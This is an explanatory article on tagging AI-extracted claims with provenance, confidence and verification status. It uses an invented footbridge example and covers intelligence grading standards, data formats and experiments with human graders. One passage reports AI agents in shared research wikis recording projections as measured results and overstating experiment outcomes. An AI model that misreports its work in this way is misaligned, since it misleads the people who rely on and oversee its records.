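# Grading the reliability of AI-generated claims in automated pipelines

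## How a machine-made error becomes a trusted record

Grading an AI-generated claim means attaching a tag that records where the claim came from, how likely it is to be true, and what anyone has checked. A claim here is a single statement that can be true or false. People have long graded reports from other people in this way. It matters for AI because language models, the systems behind chatbots, now extract statements from documents, condense them and file them in databases, often with no person reading anything in between. Engineers call such a series of automated steps, each using the output of the one before, a pipeline.

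Some pipelines already run at scale. *From UNDRR Reports to Event Records* (Andreozzi, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that turned 10,000 documents from the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction into 3,572 records of floods, earthquakes and other disasters. Chatbots that remember their users use similar pipelines, as do wikis that AI agents write and maintain. In *Grading the Narrators*, Raja (2026) counts at least four stages that a claim in such a wiki passes through before a reader sees it: the original source, the extraction step, the model that writes the article and the model that composes the answer.

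### A wrong date in five steps

In this invented example of how an error spreads, the council of a small town, Kellmouth, keeps a web page about a footbridge. Under the line "Posted 9 March 2021", it reads: "The footbridge probably closed in late 2019, a former council engineer recalls. The council has no records for that winter."

| Step | What the step passes on | What drops out |
|---|---|---|
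| A scraper, a program that copies web pages, saves the text | "9 March 2021. The footbridge probably closed in late 2019, a former council engineer recalls. The council has no records for that winter." | The word "Posted" beside the date |
| A model extracts a claim | Event: closure. Place: Kellmouth footbridge. Date: March 2021. Confidence: high. | The right date, the original wording, the engineer, "probably", the missing records |
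| A second model writes a summary | "After the footbridge closed in March 2021, walkers had to use the road bridge." | The confidence rating and the name of the model that extracted the date |
| A shared knowledge base stores the summary | An article, "Bridges of Kellmouth", with a link to the council's page | The fact that nobody compared the article with the page |
| An answering model replies to a resident | "It closed in March 2021", citing the article | The link to the council's page, and any sign that a machine wrote the article |

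Only the extraction step gets a fact wrong, and it makes an ordinary mistake. Andreozzi and colleagues warn that dates in disaster reports often mark publication or a policy period, and they instruct the model not to use such dates. On 171 human-annotated documents, GPT-5 reached an F1 score of 91.4% for event years. (F1 combines the share of extracted items that are correct with the share of correct items that the model found.) But the score pools all the years in a document, so swapping the dates of two disasters on the same page would not lower it. The model got the hazards, places and years all right in only 44.4% of the documents. It also received at most 12,000 characters of each text, while the median report ran to about 30,000, so any correction near the end of a long report would have been cut off.

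In the UN pipeline, the instructions call for a "high" confidence rating when the text gives an explicit hazard, a place, a time and at least one impact or piece of evidence. A record with the wrong month can meet these criteria as easily as one with the right month. Andreozzi and colleagues state that the confidence field is not a calibrated probability, and that the "verifiable" flag means a record has enough detail to be checked, not that anyone has checked it. Someone who later sees only the database's column headings would have to guess what the fields mean. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, trace the problem to the format itself. A model enters a single date in the same way whether it is uncertain between two dates or confident in one, and the neatly filled field looks as if someone had validated it.

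Summaries remove further qualifications. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compared 4,900 machine summaries with the scientific texts behind them and found that most of the ten models tested stated results more broadly than the originals had, even when instructed to be accurate. Three of the models did so in 26–73% of cases. The Kellmouth summary moves the date into a subordinate clause, where a reader takes it for granted.

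A claim can lose its doubt or attribution without any factual error. Suppose the extractor had correctly written "late 2019" and the summary had stated it flatly. A fact-checker who knew the true date would pass the sentence, even though it came from a half-remembered remark. *FACTWASH* (Kwon, 2026) gives the example of an AI assistant that hears "someone said Alice was promoted this morning" and stores "Alice was elevated to administrator status on August 3, 2026". A later step then grants Alice access she never had. How often this happens depends heavily on the material. In a blind annotation of memory writes, the loss of doubt or attribution accounted for 55% of the bad writes drawn from conversational hearsay and 7% of those drawn from business email. It may therefore be only a minor concern in a pipeline that handles invoices.

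Current designs do little to remove a claim once it is stored. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) tested six commercial and open-source memory systems on long invented conversations and scored each stage separately. In the five systems whose stored entries could be inspected, the accuracy of those entries was below 62%. Much of the shortfall came from entries that didn't match anything worth storing, since the entries that did were 82–92% accurate. Updating was worse, with five of the six systems missing more than half of the changes they should have recorded. If Kellmouth council found its missing records and corrected its page, the old date would quite possibly remain in the store. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of such systems, reports that every memory system it reviewed can write and retrieve entries, but none fully supports handling conflicts or verifying entries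 against evidence.

In *Beyond Memory*, Moreira and Sweet (2026) studied research wikis that people and AI agents maintain together, and found that agents had recorded projections as measured results. In one two-author project, the record listed two experiments as having each answered 20 out of 20 questions, but an audit found evidence for only 14 answers in one and 12 in the other.

In the last step, a stored claim comes to be treated as established. In *LaunderBench*, Jiao, Liao and Sun (2026) built 100 sets of web pages about fictional subjects. In each set, several pages repeat a claim, such as the founding date of a town, but all of them depend on one weak source, such as an anonymous guess on a forum. Seven of the twelve models tested presented the claim as established in 29–96% of cases, and the other five did so in 5% or fewer. GPT-4o could recognize the weak sourcing, but that judgment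 was lost in its summaries. Asked directly, it correctly marked 97 of the 100 claims as weak or circular. When it then answered from its own summary without seeing the pages, 76 of 100 answers called the claim established. With its own label attached to the summary, the number fell to 3.

Citations can also be circular. If a local website publishes the answer about the footbridge and the scraper copies that website, the knowledge base then holds two pages that give March 2021. *Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) describes how unsupported claims can come to corroborate themselves through repeated retrieval and summarising. Genuine corroboration needs a second source whose errors are independent of the first's, and a copy does not qualify, even if it is reworded. Models often overlook this requirement. Among the six worst performers in Jiao and colleagues' experiments, 79% of the answers that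 called a weak claim established appealed to agreement between sources.

Error laundering is the process by which an unchecked claim loses the signs of its origin and comes to be treated as established. Terms in the literature for closely similar processes include factwashing, confidence laundering and citation laundering.

### Origin, probability and checking

A tag on the Kellmouth claim would have three parts. Provenance is the record of where the claim came from and every step that changed it: the address of the council's page, the time of the copy, the name and version of each model, and the wording at each stage. Confidence is a stated probability that the claim is true. Verification status records what has been checked, by whom or what, and against which evidence.

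A confidence rating is only as useful as its calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the claims are true. If an extractor assigns 0.9 confidence to a thousand dates and about 900 are right, it is well calibrated at that level, but if only 600 are right, it is overconfident. Calibration can't be judged from a single claim, and a verbal rating such as "high" can't be checked for calibration until someone decides what share of "high" claims should be true.

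The three parts answer different questions, and a claim can do well on any one of them while doing badly on the others.

- **Good provenance only.** The tag on "March 2021" lists the page, the scraper and both models without a gap. The extractor gave the date a probability of 0.3, and nobody has looked at the page since. Anyone can trace this claim, and nobody should rely on it.
- **Good confidence only.** A well-calibrated model states, with a probability of 0.95, that the bridge closed in 2019. It produced the date from its training and can point to no document, and nobody has checked. The claim is a good bet that nobody can audit.
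- **Good verification only.** A clerk finds the contractor's invoice for the barriers, compares it with a stored claim that the bridge closed in December 2019, and signs the entry. The claim's origin is lost, and the stored probability is still the 0.3 of some earlier model. The date is sound, but if the model behind it turns out to be faulty, nobody can find the other claims that it produced.

*When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) examines stored memories whose source has since been superseded. Each memory is still correctly linked to its original source, but its content no longer holds. Retrieval does not catch this because systems commonly fetch stored claims by similarity to the question, which the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out is a proxy for relevance, not for truth or recency.

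Some grading schemes keep such judgments separate by design. The Admiralty Code, which NATO and many police forces use, grades the source and the report separately. Raja borrows a similar rule from hadith scholarship, which assesses reports about the Prophet Muhammad by examining the chain of people who passed them on. In Raja's scheme, a claim gets a grade for its chain and a separate verdict on its content. A contradiction at the end of a flawless chain goes to a human reviewer. The usual alternative, a citation to the whole page, would give the resident of Kellmouth a link but no way to tell which of the steps behind it to trust.

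Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) argue in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* that one model's approval of another's claim should not count as verification, though this is disputed. In their view, a claim gains support only from new observations or from inference rules that someone has validated externally. A second model that reads the first model's analysis and says it is correct supplies neither, but many systems would then mark the claim "validated". They add that using a stronger second model would not solve the problem.

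Much of that conclusion follows from how they define an observation, which excludes anything a language model generates. A checking model that opens the council's page and compares the dates does bring evidence back into the process, and its error rate is measurable. In a further test by Jiao and colleagues, a capable model read the pages once and attached a label to each claim. Four cheaper models, which saw only a briefing and the label, then accepted all the well-supported claims and described none of the weak ones as established. When the experimenters used a poor labeller instead, the cheaper models followed its wrong labels in 159 of 164 cases. A model's check can therefore provide real information, but it can pass on errors just as easily. Readers learn very little from the word "validated" unless the tag also names the checker and the evidence.

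### False records and machine-written training data

The wrong date can do harm in two ways, which need different remedies. First, a false claim stored as a fact misleads the people and programs that rely on it. For example, a lawyer might count a lawsuit's deadline from March 2021. Maintainers can end this harm by correcting the article, if they can find every copy.

Errors of this sort reach permanent records. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) audited scholarly work for citations to publications that do not exist, an error that careful authors should almost never make and that a search can confirm. The paper suggests, without measuring this, that similar errors are probably more common in government reports, legal filings and clinical documents, which lack comparable means of checking.

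Machine text in the training data of later models is a separate problem. Developers train new models on large collections of text, and "Bridges of Kellmouth" may end up in one. The total amount of machine-written text matters more there than any single date, because models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier ones can lose accuracy or variety, an effect known as model collapse. Someone assembling training data therefore needs the provenance entry "written by a model" even for true claims, since an accurate machine-written article adds to that total and a clerk's typing error does not. The lawyer mostly needs to know whether anyone checked the date. The two problems overlap when a new model learns the false date in training, because it can then produce "March 2021" without a source document or tag that anyone could check.

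### Evidence on whether tags help

Evidence on tags comes from different kinds of work. Written standards show what institutions want recorded, but not whether people fill in the fields well or act on them. Experiments on human graders measure how people assign and read grades, under simpler conditions than a working day. A case report can prove that an unchecked claim became an accepted fact, but not how often this happens. Mathematics shows exactly how errors multiply along a chain if its independence assumptions hold. Researchers can compare a model's stated probabilities with outcomes on questions whose answers they know, but a pipeline has no such answers for new claims. Trials in working systems come closest to real use but seldom have a complete set of true answers to score against. Studies of training on machine-made data examine the effects on later models and give a reader little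 help in deciding whether to believe a stored date.

Labels almost eliminated the error in the tests by Jiao and colleagues, but a similar experiment had mixed results. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) gave AI agents a false stored statement about an employee's access rights and found that a note marking it as unverified made no difference to two of the five models. An explicit order to distrust the memory stopped the wrong decisions, but it also made every model refuse to decide when the memory was correct. Adding a reliable staff directory as a second source restored correct decisions in all three models that Kwon tested that way. The most likely reason the two experiments differ is that Jiao and colleagues' labels came with a rule about what each label permits, while Kwon's note left the models to work out what to do. Both experiments used invented cases with known answers, so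 the scoring is exact, but they don't show how often the problem would occur in a real knowledge base.

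## The written standards: intelligence grades and data formats

Intelligence services have had written rules for grading reports since the Second World War, and engineers later defined data formats that can carry such grades between programs.

### The Admiralty Code

The Naval Intelligence Division of the British Admiralty developed the code during the war, and NATO later adopted it. An officer who receives a report gives it a letter for source reliability, which is how often the source has been right, and a number for information credibility, which is how likely this report is to be true. The labels below come from NATO's 2016 intelligence doctrine, AJP-2.1, and the explanations paraphrase its 2003 standard, STANAG 2511.

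| Letter | Source reliability | When to give it |
|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | A tried and trusted source that users can depend on |
| B | Usually reliable | A source with past successes, but some doubt in particular cases |
| C | Fairly reliable | An occasional source that deserves some trust |
| D | Not usually reliable | A source that has been wrong more often than right |
| E | Unreliable | A source whose record deserves no trust at all |
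| F | Reliability cannot be judged | A source that nobody has used before |

| Number | Information credibility | When to give it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Confirmed by other sources | Existing information agrees, and it certainly came from a different source |
| 2 | Probably true | Earlier reports make it likely, but nobody can guarantee that the sources are independent |
| 3 | Possibly true | There is too little confirmation for a higher grade, but no conflict with earlier reports |
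| 4 | Doubtful | It tends to conflict with earlier reports |
| 5 | Improbable | It flatly contradicts earlier reports, or departs sharply from an established pattern |
| 6 | Truth cannot be judged | Nothing is available to compare it with |

A report graded A3 may be true and comes from a source with an excellent record, while one graded F2 is probably true and comes from a source that nobody has used before. F and 6 come last on their scales, but they mean that no judgment is possible. A program that sorted claims by letter would therefore wrongly rank an untested source below one known to be unreliable.

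Graders must choose the letter and the number independently, because a source's reliability does not determine whether a particular claim is true. Experiments suggest that they often fail to do so.

The numbers largely measure agreement with what the service already believes, a weakness that matters for automated use. If the Kellmouth knowledge base holds "March 2021" and a new document correctly gives December 2019, the new date gets a 5 because it contradicts earlier information. The code also has no percentages. NATO never fixed how often a B source should be right, so nobody can check whether a service's B sources are as good as they should be.

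### Likelihood and analytic confidence

The Admiralty Code applies to incoming reports. US agencies follow Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 203, *Analytic Standards*, for the conclusions that analysts draw from those reports. The directive, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) issued in January 2015, matches terms for likelihood to seven probability ranges.

| Terms | Probability |
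|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% |

With numbers attached, the words become testable. Of all the events an agency calls "likely", somewhere between 55% and 80% should happen.

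Analytic confidence is a rating of the evidence behind a judgment, separate from the judgment's likelihood. It depends on the quantity and quality of the sources and on how well the analyst understands the subject. ICD 203 attaches no numbers to it, and US intelligence estimates usually express it as high, moderate or low. The directive forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because readers easily mistake one for the other. An analyst in Kellmouth would write: "The footbridge probably closed in late 2019. Our analytic confidence is low, because the date rests on one person's memory."

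A claim's probability and the strength of its evidence can't be rated entirely separately. If an analyst puts an event at 99%, the evidence can hardly be weak. Near the middle of the scale, though, the two ratings carry quite different information. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and more research won't change that. A date can also be rated 50% likely because nobody has looked at the records, and then a single document may settle it. Storing both ratings would let a pipeline identify which claims are most worth checking, which isn't possible with a single "confidence" field.

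### Rules for citing AI output

ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (ICD 206) requires every disseminated version of a covered report to include sourcing information, with some exceptions. In December 2024, ODNI supplemented it with Intelligence Community Standard (ICS) 206-01, which covers public and commercial information and includes rules for citing AI. ICS 206-01 replaced a 2017 standard that, according to Federal News Network, was not public.

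Zubic's *ICS 206–01*, a guide for analysts who work with open sources, lists what they must now document about an AI tool:

- the name of the tool or system
- the model version and relevant parameters
- the origin of the training data
- measures of performance, such as precision and recall (the two shares that an F1 score combines)

According to Pangea Research, this much detail is needed because the same model can give meaningfully different results with different settings or a different prompt.

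Mason's *Reliable and Verifiable OSINT* quotes the standard's own example for generative AI. The example names an invented platform and reproduces the prompt, which requests a formal report on Beijing with citations from *National Geographic*. A reader can see how the text was produced and could try the prompt again. But the example gives no verification status, since it doesn't record whether anyone opened the citations. Mason presents it as a source descriptor, a short narrative about whatever affects the quality or credibility of a single source. A program can't easily sort or filter by such a narrative.

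Two further rules fit automated pipelines well. Pangea Research explains that when a data provider is not the original source, the citation should give the owner or creator of the data, the place that hosts it and any changes made since. If a fast-changing source helped shape the conclusions, the agency must keep a record of it for at least a year, so it would still have the council's page in its original wording even if the council rewrote it the next day.

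However, the duties depend on the product. According to Pangea Research, an analytic assessment needs full citations with descriptions of quality, while internal research holdings need only good metadata. Mason counts databases among the covered products, so the full duties presumably apply to databases an agency distributes but not to those it keeps for its own use. This leaves a gap for AI pipelines, where a claim may pass through several internal stores before it reaches a product that needs citations. The footbridge date, for example, had lost its source wording long before that point.

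A few weeks later, ODNI filled part of the gap with *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), or ICD 505. The directive requires an agency to tell recipients when its AI produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, unless security or operational reasons prevent it. Agencies must also keep AI outputs traceable to their inputs "to the maximum extent practicable". The directive uses "AI provenance" to mean the history of the model itself, which agencies are to track with the help of a central registry. Most of the directive does not apply to free public tools that an agency uses unmodified.

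Jason Barrett, the official responsible for open-source intelligence, told GovCIO Media & Research that ICS 206-01 was the first of several necessary updates. As of July 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Community Directives*, a list of published rules, included no directive on AI or sourcing later than ICD 505. An archived ODNI list carries a notice that the intelligence policies are under review.

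In April 2026, CIA deputy director Michael Ellis said the agency had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time (Government Executive, 2026). He also described planned tools that will help draft key judgments and compare drafts with the agency's standards. One model could then grade how well another model's draft meets those standards.

According to a June 2026 commentary in The Cipher Brief, Ellis said that analysts were still experimenting with ways to evaluate, validate and cite what AI gives them. One of the open questions the commentary lists is what level of confidence should accompany a machine's findings. A May opinion piece in the same publication proposed that the sourcing standards cover the data fed to a model, the prompts and the reasons for choosing that model. ICS 206-01 already covers prompts, but it applies to public and commercial information,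 so an AI summary of secret reports would need a separate rule.

### Grading a model as a source

These rules don't settle whether a model should get a letter, or which one. In the Kellmouth example the source is the former engineer. The council published the recollection, and the extraction model acted more like an interpreter, who can garble a message but has no knowledge of its subject. It is better to grade the engineer and the extractor separately, because a single letter for the whole chain would hide which of them went wrong. A model is itself the source only when it answers from its training, with no document to point to.

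Under NATO's definition, a source that nobody has used before gets an F. *A Spy's Guide to Running AI*, by the former national security officers O'Neil, Lawler and Mears, applies the same principle to AI. It advises treating an updated or retrained model as a new source, because its earlier reliability doesn't carry over automatically. Applied strictly, this could leave a model at F for most of the time it is in use, since developers replace their models so often. It would also discard information, because a new version usually shares a good deal with the old one.

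A model needs an F (reliability cannot be judged) only until someone tests it on documents with known answers. An informant's record builds up only as events unfold, but a model can process a thousand such documents in an afternoon. The documents should be recent or private, because a model may have seen public ones in training and would then do better on the test than in actual use. The test should also use the pipeline's own prompt and settings. Since a provider can change a hosted model without changing its name, the tag needs the date of each run as well as the version.

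O'Neil and colleagues recommend asking for a model's record on the specific type of task, but the Admiralty Code gives each source only one letter. If an extractor gets 97% of place names right and 70% of dates, a grade based on its average accuracy would understate the reliability of its place names and overstate that of its dates. Human informants' reliability also varies by subject, but their handlers can often guess how. A harbour clerk, for example, knows about ships and probably not about cabinet meetings. It is harder to guess that a model good at place names will be poor at dates, so a pipeline needs a measured grade for each type of claim.

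**Confirmation by a second model.** NATO labels grade 1 "confirmed by other sources", but its wording is stricter than that label suggests. A report earns a 1 only if the existing information certainly came from a different source. A second model that reads the same council page can show that the first one copied the date correctly, but it adds no new source for the date. Two models that agree from memory may have learned the claim from the same web pages, and O'Neil and colleagues cite research in which different models' outputs converged. Since nobody can guarantee independence in such a case, the claim can get a 2 at best, and only if other information makes it likely.

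If the second model finds the contractor's invoice for the barriers, the claim may deserve a 1, but because of the invoice rather than the second model. A human witness may not be independent of the models either. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in a CIA journal, warns officers that fabricators may use AI. An honest witness may also have asked a chatbot.

### Formats that programs can read

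A grade in a footnote is of little use to the next program in a pipeline, but several data formats can store parts of a tag so that software can search them.

PROV, a standard that the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published in 2013, describes provenance with three kinds of thing. An entity is something with a history, such as a web page or a claim. An activity is something that happens over time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for what happened, and may be a person, an organisation or a piece of software. In Kellmouth the saved page is an entity, the extraction run is an activity that used it, and the claim is an entity that the run generated. The model is the agent associated with the run, and it acted on behalf of whoever operates the pipeline.

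Named links join all of these, and a program can follow them back from the claim to the council's page, or forward from a faulty model to every claim it produced. The maintainers need that list of claims once they discover that the model confuses dates. PROV's core vocabulary has no field for the probability that a claim is true.

RDF, another W3C format, stores facts as triples of subject, property and value, such as "footbridge, closed in, March 2021". Version 1.2 makes it simpler to attach information to a triple. A database can give one occurrence of the triple an identifier and record which model extracted it and when. If two models extract the same triple, each occurrence can have its own identifier and record.

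Describing a triple in this way does not assert it. A database can therefore record that a model generated March 2021 as the closing date without storing that date as a fact, and an ordinary query for the closing date will not return it. This directly guards against error laundering, but only if the designers do not also assert every triple for convenience.

A nanopublication packages a single assertion, typically a scientific finding, with its provenance and a record of who published the package and when. Its address can include a code computed from the content, so that altered text no longer matches the address. A match shows that nobody has altered the assertion, but the assertion may still be false. Authors correct a nanopublication by issuing a new one that replaces it, and the old version remains readable.

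Wikidata, the open database that supplies facts to Wikipedia, handles disagreement by letting editors rank each statement as preferred, normal or deprecated. Editors deprecate statements known to be wrong and may add the reason. Keeping a wrong date on file instead of deleting it lets the next person or program that finds it on the web see that somebody has already rejected it. A value that was once correct keeps its normal rank while the current one becomes preferred.

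Wikidata's simplest type of query returns only the best-ranked values, so it leaves out the rejected date. But it also leaves out the references and qualifying details, so a program that copies the result gets the value without its tag, which remains in the database.

STIX 2.1, a format for exchanging information about cyberattacks, has a confidence field that records how sure the creator is that the data are correct, from 0 to 100. The specification includes a conversion from the Admiralty numbers, which software must use when it displays the field on the Admiralty scale.

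| Admiralty number | STIX value | Range that converts back |
|---|---|---|
| 1, confirmed by other sources | 90 | 80–100 |
| 2, probably true | 70 | 60–79 |
| 3, possibly true | 50 | 40–59 |
| 4, doubtful | 30 | 20–39 |
| 5, improbable | 10 | 0–19 |
| 6, truth cannot be judged | field left out | none |

The conversion is convenient but loses a lot of information. It ignores the letter, so A3 and E3 both become 50. The values are also not measured probabilities. NATO gives a 3 to an unconfirmed report that conflicts with nothing, and those criteria are little help in judging whether half of such reports are true.

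STIX has a similar table for the US likelihood terms, but the ranges differ slightly: "likely" covers 60–79 in STIX and 55–80% in ICD 203. An officer may therefore grade a report 2, one program may store the grade as 70, and another may display it as "likely". The final reader sees what looks like a probability estimate, although nobody made one. STIX's handling of a 6 is the better part of the design, because it omits the field and so keeps "unknown" from becoming a low score or an even chance.

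### A complete tag for the footbridge

None of these formats covers the whole tag alone, but together they can. The entry below is for the wrong date in Kellmouth, a week after it was extracted. All names and figures are invented.

| Field | Entry | Format that can hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | No. 417: the Kellmouth footbridge closed in March 2021 | RDF 1.2, described but not asserted |
| Source wording | "The footbridge probably closed in late 2019, a former council engineer recalls. The council has no records for that winter." | PROV entity |
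| Origin | A former council engineer, speaking from memory; published by Kellmouth council on 9 March 2021 | PROV agents |
| Steps | 4 May 2026: scraper 2.3 saved the page. Same day: Extractor-1, March 2026 version, prompt 12, produced the claim | PROV activities |
| Source reliability | Engineer: F. Extractor-1: C for dates | An added field |
| Information credibility | 4 May: 6, nothing to compare it with. 11 May: 5, contradicts the page | An added field |
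| Confidence | 4 May: 0.70, because 140 of the last 200 dates that Extractor-1 rated "high" were right. 11 May: 0.02, a clerk's estimate | STIX, as 70 and then 2 |
| Verification status | 11 May 2026: a clerk compared the claim with the saved page, which gives late 2019. Nobody has looked for other evidence | PROV activity, with the clerk as agent |
| Standing | Deprecated. Replaced by no. 418: a former council engineer recalls that the footbridge probably closed in late 2019 | Wikidata rank; nanopublication replacement |

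The source wording is perhaps the most useful line, because anyone who reads it next to the claim can see the mistake without opening another document. The replacement claim is about what the engineer recalls, so it keeps both the attribution and the doubt.

The tag keeps the original probability of 0.70 even though it proved far too high. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle*, a proposal by practitioners who build intelligence programs around AI, explains that a judgment can be scored fairly against the outcome only if it stays as its maker recorded it. In their design, each item also carries its source, the system action that surfaced it, and every decision an analyst made about it. They caution that a model's account of its own reasoning is not a faithful record of how it reached a conclusion. The software that runs the pipeline should therefore write the "Steps" line from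 its own logs instead of asking the model what it did.

In a store with a million claims, most tags would be shorter, and the verification line would usually record that nobody has checked the claim, because no clerk can read every page. That is still useful if later steps act on it. When the second model writes its sentence about walkers and the road bridge, it has to attach the number 417, or the sentence will have no link to the record in the database. The formats provide a place for that number, but the pipeline's designers have to make the model use it.

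### Marks on whole files

Some better-known marks of origin apply to files, not claims. C2PA, an industry standard for images, video, audio and documents, attaches a signed record of a file's origin and editing history. A valid signature shows that the record belongs to the file and that nobody has tampered with it. A watermark is a hidden signal in the content, such as a statistical pattern in a model's choice of words. Neither helps much once an extractor has reduced a document to a database entry, because the signed record stays with the original file and an entry such as a date is too short to hold a statistical pattern.

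Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark its output in a machine-readable way, and requires those who use it to disclose deepfakes and certain texts on matters of public interest. Users don't have to disclose that a text is AI-generated if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Article 50 applies from 2 August 2026, but EU legislators agreed in May 2026 to give generative systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to add the machine-readable marks.

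All these marks concern who or what made a file, not whether its contents are accurate. A summary correctly labelled as machine-made can be accurate, and a signed photograph of the council's notice board would reproduce any error on the notice.

The written standards set out what a careful organisation should record, and ICD 203 also defines the words, but the standards contain no evidence that recording this information works.

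## Experiments on people who assign and read grades

The Admiralty Code rests on two assumptions, that officers judge the letter and the number separately and that readers understand a grade as the grader meant it. Psychologists have tested both since the 1960s, at first with US Army officers and more recently with Canadian and British analysts. The reports in these experiments came from people rather than models, but people also fill in or act on many of the tags in an AI pipeline, and a grade is no easier to assign or read when the claim comes from a model.

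### How officers assign grades

Baker, McKendry and Mace (1968) studied the grades on short field reports that passed through a computer system during a US Army exercise. Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, gives their main figures. Fewer than half of the reports had any grades. When officers gave grades, the letter and number held the same place on their scales in 87% of cases, as in A1, B2 or C3. B2 made up 74% of all grades.

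A grade that is nearly always B2 gives the reader little information, but the pattern doesn't prove that officers copied one half from the other. If 80% of sources deserved a B and 80% of reports deserved a 2, officers who judged the two separately would give B2 in 64% of cases. Good sources also send more true reports, so the two halves should agree to some extent. Samet points out that when an officer knows nothing else about a report, the source's record is the best available guide to whether the report is true. Still, only 13% of the grades fell outside the matching pairs, and the code has two scales so that officers can record mismatches, such as an unlikely story from a good source.

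A 1978 study by Miron and colleagues, cited in *The effect of source reliability and information credibility* (Kelly, Budescu and colleagues, 2025), suggests that graders use the source's reliability as a shortcut for judging the report's credibility, but not the reverse. *Improving information evaluation for intelligence production* (Irwin and Mandel, 2019) offers another explanation, that B2 is the safest grade to defend because it presents the report as useful and the source as trustworthy without making the grader sound overconfident or uncritical.

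A pipeline can also give most claims the same grade, and its maintainers can check for this by counting how often each grade appears. If an extractor rates nine claims in ten "high", the rating does little to help a clerk find the claims that need checking.

In a follow-up, Baker and Mace asked officers on an intelligence course to grade reports that had a model answer. The officers' letters differed from it about one time in seven, and their numbers about half the time. A flow diagram that led them through a series of simple questions did not help. The model answer was the instructors' opinion, so the experiment measured agreement with the instructors, not accuracy. Assigning a number is harder because it requires comparing the report with everything already on file, but officers don't seem to notice the difference. When Samet later asked 37 officers which half of the grade was easier to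 assign, 18 chose the letter and 19 the number.

### How readers interpret grades

Samet's 37 officers were US Army captains near the end of an intelligence course. They did the same paper exercises twice, two weeks apart, and could consult the army manual during the main tasks.

In one task, the captains read that the enemy would definitely attack one of two camps. One report named camp X and the other camp Y. The reports otherwise differed only in their grades, and one always had the better letter while the other had the better number, as with A3 and C1. Each captain judged 100 such pairs. The captains chose the report with the better number 72% of the time in the first session and 78% in the second. Only one captain chose the report with the better letter most of the time in both sessions.

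In another task, the captains had to imagine that a computer fault had wiped out half of each grade. Given a B, for example, they had to estimate the chance that the missing number was a 4. Ten of the 37 treated the two halves as unrelated and gave every possible number the same chance. The other 27 expected the halves to match, so they thought a C most probably went with a 3.

The ten had followed the manual, under which officers are supposed to judge the letter and the number separately. Their estimates would have been badly wrong in the field exercise, where a B nearly always came with a 2. The 27 had a more accurate idea of what graders do, but a reader who can predict the number from the letter gains little from seeing both.

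Samet also asked the captains for the probability that a report was true, given only its number. The table compares their answers with the values that software must use when converting Admiralty numbers to the STIX format. The standard deviation measures how much the captains' answers varied.

| Admiralty number | STIX value | Captains' average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, confirmed by other sources | 90 | 93% | 9 points |
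| 2, probably true | 70 | 79% | 10 points |
| 3, possibly true | 50 | 61% | 14 points |
| 4, doubtful | 30 | 38% | 16 points |
| 5, improbable | 10 | 21% | 16 points |

On average, the captains gave each grade a probability 3 to 11 points higher than STIX does. Neither column measures how often reports with each grade turned out to be true, so we can't tell which is more accurate.

The captains disagreed widely about the probabilities, with answers ranging from 40% to 80% for both "possibly true" and a "fairly reliable" source. They agreed much more about order. When Samet had them rate all 25 combinations of A to E with 1 to 5, the average correlation between two captains' rankings was 0.89, where 1 would mean identical rankings. A knowledge base can therefore use grades to sort claims for checking, but it can't safely use them for a rule such as "publish anything that is at least 70% likely",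 because one reader would pass a claim graded 3 and another would reject it.

In those combined ratings, a one-step drop in the number lowered the estimate by about 15 points, and a one-step drop in the letter lowered it by about 7.

These results probably make officers look more consistent than they are. Of the 49 captains who attended both sessions, Samet excluded 12 because some of their answers were incoherent. The remaining captains gave similar answers when they repeated a task, but were less consistent from one task to another. According to Kelly and colleagues, in about a third of cases a captain's choice between two reports contradicted the probabilities that captain gave them, or the captain gave both reports the same probability.

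### Newer experiments with analysts

Kelly and colleagues ran a larger test with 74 intelligence analysts (52 Canadian and 22 British) and 175 members of the public in Canada and the United States. Each person saw six grades, including A1, A5, E1 and E5, with no report attached. For each grade, they used sliders to rate how accurate, informative and trustworthy information with that grade would be, and how likely they would be to use it.

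Better letters and better numbers both raised the ratings in both groups. Unlike Samet, Kelly and colleagues found little sign that the number mattered more than the letter. Analysts rated E1 information as more likely to be accurate than A5 information, but their ratings showed no difference in two less extreme comparisons of the same kind, and the public's showed none in any of the three. Kelly and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because Samet attached the grades to a plausible report of an attack, while they showed the grades alone. Samet's captains also judged whether an event would happen, rather than the quality of a piece of information.

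People answered differently when asked how "trustworthy" the information was. Analysts gave the higher rating to the report with the better source in all three comparisons, and the public did so in two. By that measure, A5 information, which comes from an excellent source but contradicts what the service already knows, was more trustworthy than E1 information that other sources had confirmed. A reviewer who has to mark stored claims as "trustworthy" may rate the website instead. Asking how likely the claim is to be true avoids this. It is also closer to what people act on, since the accuracy rating predicted whether someone would use the information for each of the four extreme grades. Among analysts, the trustworthiness rating added nothing to that prediction.

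**Conflicting grades.** Mandel, Irwin, Dhami and Budescu (2023) had reported that people read a grade less consistently when its halves conflict. Their 57 participants rated some grades twice, and the two ratings were closer for A1 or E5 than for A5 or E1. This is plausible because a reader of A5 has to decide each time which half to believe. If it were true, it would be a reason not to show readers two scores.

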